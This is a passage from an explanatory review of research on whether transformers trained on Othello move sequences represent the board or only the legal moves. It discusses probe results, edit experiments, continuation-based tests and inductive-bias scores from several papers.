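Balogh and Jelasity have released their models, so researchers could run the missing test on them. They would train probes at every layer, with separate probes for each player's turn, and then delete or move pieces at one layer at a time. To rule out edits that only make certain moves less likely, they should score the moves that the edit makes legal, such as a rook's moves along a file it has opened. Random vectors of the same length would serve as a control. If the models predict the newly legal moves after edits to the middle layers but not the last one, the two sets of results agree. If no layer's edits produce those predictions, even at carefully chosen strengths, Balogh and Jelasity are right about these models.

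A successful edit would still show only that the network can respond to a changed board, perhaps by a route it seldom uses in ordinary games. Researchers could check this using the illegal replies from the attacks. Whenever a model makes one, they could read the board from the middle layers and compare it with the real position. If the board is wrong, they could correct it and run the remaining layers again. If the reply then becomes legal, that would show that the model had been relying on the wrong board in normal play. If the board was already right, or correcting it makes no difference, the mistake must come from how the model applies the rules or from a route to its moves that bypasses the board.

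## Whether models track boards or only sets of legal moves

Black's opening moves C5 and D6 lead to different boards, but White has the same three replies to both: C4, C6 and E6. Suppose White plays C6, which flips D5 in either game. Black then has four legal moves:

| Moves so far | Black's legal moves |
|---|---|
| C5 C6 | C7, D6, E3, F4 |
| D6 C6 | B6, C5, E3, F4 |

C7 is legal only in the first game, because the run it flanks ends at the black disc on C5. B6 is legal only in the second, because its run ends at D6.

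A model that had to predict only White's reply could merge the two boards without predicting any worse, but one that has to predict the whole game must tell them apart one move later. If it could not recover the difference, its best prediction after C6 would be an average of the two games, with 1/4 each on E3 and F4 and 1/8 on each of the other four moves. A quarter of its probability would fall on illegal moves, and the expected penalty would rise from log 4, or about 1.39, to 1.73.

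Training penalises a model that never recovers the difference, but that doesn't mean the model must represent it straight after the opening move, before any prediction depends on it.

### Why a transformer can put off the difference

When a transformer predicts Black's reply to C6, its attention can retrieve from the first move whether it was C5 or D6, so the vector at the first move doesn't have to summarise the game. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) argues that transformers are therefore under no pressure to compress the past into such summaries. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that a next-token predictor's final vector can lack information that later tokens depend on.

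Keeping the difference is even less useful in the last layer. Attention in each layer reads the previous layer's output at earlier positions, so no later position reads the last layer's output. Whatever that layer adds at C5 affects only the prediction of White's reply. A recurrent network, by contrast, passes a running summary from one move to the next and has to keep the difference in it.

The difference could still be represented somewhere in the transformer. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on sequences made of two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. An ideal predictor of these sequences moves through 36 states of knowledge, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Linear regression couldn't recover the 36 states from any single layer,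 but could from all the layers joined together. Distances between the recovered states closely matched the true distances (R² of 0.95), but differences in next-bit predictions explained them poorly (R² of 0.31). A regression on all the layers has more inputs to fit with, and the transformer was tiny. Still, the result makes it plausible that a transformer keeps distinctions that matter for later predictions somewhere other than its last layer. Shai and colleagues note that in games like Othello and chess the corresponding states are the boards.

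### Comparing whole continuations

A test of next moves can almost entirely miss a model's failure to tell different boards apart. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players keep dropping discs until the grid is full. On a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows, a model that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it encodes nothing about the grid. They also prove that a model which accepts exactly the legal moves in every position has recovered the game completely, so the risk is in testing models that are nearly but not exactly right.

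They therefore compare continuations of many moves, and count a model as accepting a move if it gives it a probability above 1%. There are two tests:

- **Compression** takes two move orders that reach the same board. The researchers sample 30 continuations from the model after one order, and the pair passes only if the model also accepts every move in them after the other order.
- **Distinction** takes two different boards and looks for the shortest continuations that are legal from one but not the other. For the boards after C5 and D6, "C6 C7" is one of these. Recall is the share of such continuations that the model also accepts from one board only. Precision is the share of the model's own distinguishing continuations that are correct.

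Thirty samples can miss a discrepancy, so the compression score is an upper bound. The researchers applied both tests to the two trained versions of Othello-GPT:

| Network | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The synthetic version treats move orders alike when they reach the same board and differently when they don't. The championship version never passes the compression test, but this score overstates its failure. Each pair is tested on thirty continuations of about 50 moves, some 1,500 moves in total, and fails if any one of them falls below the threshold. The synthetic version gives most legal moves a probability far above 1% and illegal moves one far below it, but a model of skilled play should put many legal moves near 1%.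 A pair would fail if a move had a probability of 1.1% after one order and 0.9% after the other, even though the two predictions are nearly the same.

Another experiment doesn't have this problem. The researchers had each network play out games by always choosing its top move, but replaced some of its choices with random legal moves. The table shows the share of games in which every move was legal:

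| Share of moves replaced | Championship | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 66% | 99% |
| 10% | 5% | 97% |
| 25% | 1% | 97% |
| 50% | 1% | 99% |

With 1% of moves replaced, about 55% of 60-move games contain no replacement. Assuming those games all stayed legal, only about a quarter of the games with a replacement did. The results were similar when the researchers substituted the legal move that the network ranked lowest. The championship version evidently depends on games following familiar sequences of moves. Balogh and Jelasity found a milder contrast in chess, where the moves their models accept match the legal ones more closely after training on random games than after training on curated ones.

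Cao and colleagues conclude from the championship results that a model can predict legal moves almost perfectly, and probes can read its board almost perfectly, while it probably relies on memorised statistics. The championship version is a poor example of this, because it makes illegal moves fairly often and probes read its board much less accurately than the synthetic version's.

The 2024 paper's main experiment is a better example. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi rides through Manhattan. The model trained on random routes almost always predicted a legal turn, and a linear probe found the current intersection 99% of the time. Yet only half of the pairs of routes passed the compression test, though every pair passed when the researchers checked just the next turn. Part of the failure came from too little training. When Teoh and colleagues repeated the experiment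 with six passes through the data instead of one, the score rose to 0.65. It reached 0.71 when they also trained the model to predict its own next internal vector.

### Fine-tuning on random labels

The synthetic version of Othello-GPT passes both tests, but those tests examine only its predictions, and it could pass by rereading the moves each time the difference matters. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) study what a trained model builds on when it learns a new task. Any small set of examples fits many rules, and a learner's inductive bias is the kind of rule it tends to pick. A model with an inductive bias towards the board should treat two move orders that reach the same board as the same case.

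To test this, they give every board a random label, 0 or 1. One set of labels might assign 1 to the board after C5 and 0 to the board after D6, and another might assign 1 to both. They fine-tune the model (continue its training) on 100 labelled move sequences and record its answers on other sequences. They do this 100 times with new labels, starting from the same trained model. Let m(x) be the fine-tuned model's answer for the sequence x. The two scores are

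R-IB = P[ m(x) = m(x′) | same board ]

D-IB = 1 − P[ m(x) = m(x′) | different boards ]

where the probabilities run over the sets of labels and over pairs of sequences. R-IB measures whether the model respects the board, by giving equal answers for equal boards. D-IB measures whether it distinguishes boards. A model that always answers 1 would have a perfect R-IB, so both are needed. Random labels agree half the time, so even an ideal model would give the same answer for half the pairs of different boards. The researchers rescale both scores so that 1 is ideal and 0 is uninformative.

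The test sequences were chosen to make it harder to identify a board from its occupied squares alone. In a random sample of games, two sequences nearly always reach the same board exactly when they contain the same moves in a different order. The test therefore uses 210 openings that all play the same ten squares in different legal orders, along with the shorter openings these contain. Different orders can flip different discs, so sequences that occupy the same squares can reach different boards.

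The table compares networks trained on Othello games with untrained networks that learned the labels from scratch. All except the transformer are recurrent or use a similar running summary:

| Network | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, trained | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
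| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

The trained transformer's top move is legal 99.9% of the time, but training on Othello did not make it more likely to give the same answer when boards match, and made it less likely to give different answers when they differ. If the rescaling is linear, it gives the same answer for 85% of pairs with the same board and 69% of pairs with different boards. Vafa and colleagues conclude that these models don't use the board as an inductive bias on new tasks.

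The untrained transformer has a high R-IB even though it has learned nothing about Othello. Two move sequences that reach the same board must contain the same squares, and an untrained transformer preserves little about their order, so it tends to give the same answers for both. The untrained score is therefore a high baseline. Even so, a model that based its answers on the board alone would score 1, and the trained transformer scores well below that.

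The D-IB scores are harder to interpret because a perfect score requires a model to answer independently for any two different boards, however similar they are. The boards after C5 and D6, for example, differ on only two of 64 squares. A network that stored every square perfectly, and learned a label as a weighted sum over squares, would usually give those boards the same answer and lose points for distinguishing them badly. Fine-tuning a network that receives the true board as input would show what score to expect, but the paper has no such control for Othello.

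Raising the number of examples from 100 to 500 also increases the trained transformer's D-IB from 0.624 to 0.853, but lowers its R-IB from 0.703 to 0.578. The fall in R-IB supports the researchers' conclusion better than anything in the table, because extra examples that all depend on the board should, if anything, make a model use the board more.

### Grouping boards by their legal moves

If the models don't generalise from the board, they might generalise from the legal set. In that case, they should confuse the boards after C5 and D6 more often than two boards with different legal moves. Vafa and colleagues tested this by splitting D-IB into pairs of different boards that share a legal set and pairs that don't:

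| Trained network | Same legal set | Different legal sets |
|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

Every network separates boards less well when they have the same legal moves. But no network scores 0, which would mean that it merged those boards.

This grouping also can't be the main reason for the low D-IB scores. The transformer scores 0.624 overall and 0.625 on pairs with different legal sets. For the two scores to be that close, pairs with the same legal set must make up only about 1% of the total, so nearly all of the transformer's failures to distinguish boards involve boards with different legal moves.

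The gap might also arise because the boards are similar. Boards with the same set of legal moves tend to share most of their discs, as the C5 and D6 boards do, so a network that compared boards square by square would also confuse them more often. Comparing pairs that differ on the same number of squares would distinguish the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report this comparison, or the same split for untrained networks.

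In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models to output the whole board. The predicted board was often wrong somewhere, but the legal moves on it frequently matched the real ones exactly. They take this to mean that a model recovers enough of the board to work out the legal moves. (The main text describes this as a result for foundation models in general, but the figure's caption mentions only Mamba models, which can't reread earlier moves as a transformer can.)

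Some of these matches would occur by chance, because many squares don't affect which moves are legal next. The result would be stronger if the models' errors left the legal moves unchanged more often than the same number of errors on random squares did.

### The case against board probes, and the replies

These results seem to conflict with the near-perfect accuracy of board probes on Othello-GPT. Vafa and colleagues argue that such probes can't settle what a model has learned. A probe may be able to predict many descriptions of the game from a network's activations, including the board, the set of legal moves and the list of moves played, and a high score for one doesn't show which the network uses. Probe scores also depend on how researchers label the board, as the gap between absolute and relative encoding showed. R-IB and D-IB depend only on whether two boards are equal, so the labelling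 doesn't affect them.

Edits partly answer the first objection, because they show that Othello-GPT's move predictions depend on the board that a probe decodes, but they don't show that a model fine-tuned on a new task would use that board. A network could use the board in its middle layers to find legal moves, then pass mostly the legal moves to its last layer, where a new output is usually attached. Fine-tuning on a few examples might then pick up whatever stands out most in that layer, even if a probe with far more training data could still find the board there. Researchers could check this by attaching the new output to each layer. If R-IB were much higher in the middle layers, the two methods would be measuring different parts of the network.

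One published reply, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), deals only with the paper's experiments on planetary orbits, where a transformer predicted positions accurately but learned no sensible law of gravity. It attributes that failure partly to splitting each coordinate into 7,000 unrelated tokens. Liu and colleagues recovered Newtonian forces by using continuous coordinates, adding noise in training and limiting attention to the most recent positions. Limiting attention this way wouldn't carry over to Othello, because the last few moves don't determine the board.

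The best reply on Othello itself comes from Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. They trained a transformer on random games and divided each board's squares into those that affect which moves are legal next and those that don't. Linear probes decoded the squares that don't affect legal moves less accurately at every layer, and the gap grew with depth, as expected if later layers concentrate on the next move. But the probes still decoded those squares better than chance.

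To explain this, Rofin and colleagues divide the training signal for a vector into three parts. The direct part comes from predicting the next move. The second part, which *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) calls pre-caching, comes from predicting later moves, since those predictions can use the vector through attention. The third part, circuit sharing, arises because a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a circuit learned because a square matters at one point in a game also runs at points where it doesn't. For instance, after the opening move C5, the disc on C5 has no effect on White's replies, but the network needs to track that square at many other points.

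They retrained the network from the same starting weights and measured how far each part of the signal pushed it towards its final representation of each square. These are the 95% confidence intervals:

| Part of the signal | Squares that affect the next legal set | Other squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

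For squares that don't affect the next move, the direct signal has no clear effect, and circuit sharing contributes most. This explains why a network would best represent the squares that determine which moves are legal, while still representing the others. Rofin and colleagues present this explanation as a refinement of the 2025 result.

The linear probe on Othello-GPT classifies 99.6% of squares correctly overall, which limits how much worse it can do on the other squares. If those squares made up half the board and accounted for all of the probe's errors, it would still classify 99.2% of them correctly. Some of them are empty and therefore easy to classify, but a probe could not score this high on a network that kept only the set of legal moves.

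### Whether new tasks can use the board

The 2025 paper also contains evidence that training on Othello helps with new tasks that depend on the board. The researchers fine-tuned each network to answer three questions after every move: whether Black or White has more discs, whether Black has more discs in the top or bottom half, and whether Black has more discs along the edges. The transformer trained on Othello did better than the untrained one on all three:

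| Question | Untrained transformer | Trained transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Who has more discs | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Top or bottom half | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Edges | 96.7% | 99.6% |

None of these answers follows from the set of legal moves alone. They depend on simple counts over squares, which are much better suited than random labels to a network that stores its board square by square.

Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better inductive-bias scores also do better on these tasks, but their published scores show the opposite. They combine the two inductive-bias scores as R-IB/(1 − D-IB), where higher is better, and report its correlation with accuracy, without signs, as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 for the three questions. Recomputing the correlations from their scores for the ten networks gives the same magnitudes, but all three are negative. The 0.96 comes mostly from the untrained RNN,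 which has an extreme combined score and does badly on the task. For the transformer, training on Othello lowers the combined score from about 4.5 to 1.9 while raising accuracy on every question. The inductive-bias scores therefore don't predict how well a network can learn to use the board.

Probe accuracy was a better predictor in at least one other setting. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) trained transformers on Rubik's Cubes, then improved their solving with reinforcement learning. When only the amount of initial training varied, the models gained more from reinforcement learning if probes could read the cube's state more accurately from their activations. Longer initial training could have caused both the higher probe accuracy and the larger gains, so this doesn't prove that the models used the state that probes read.
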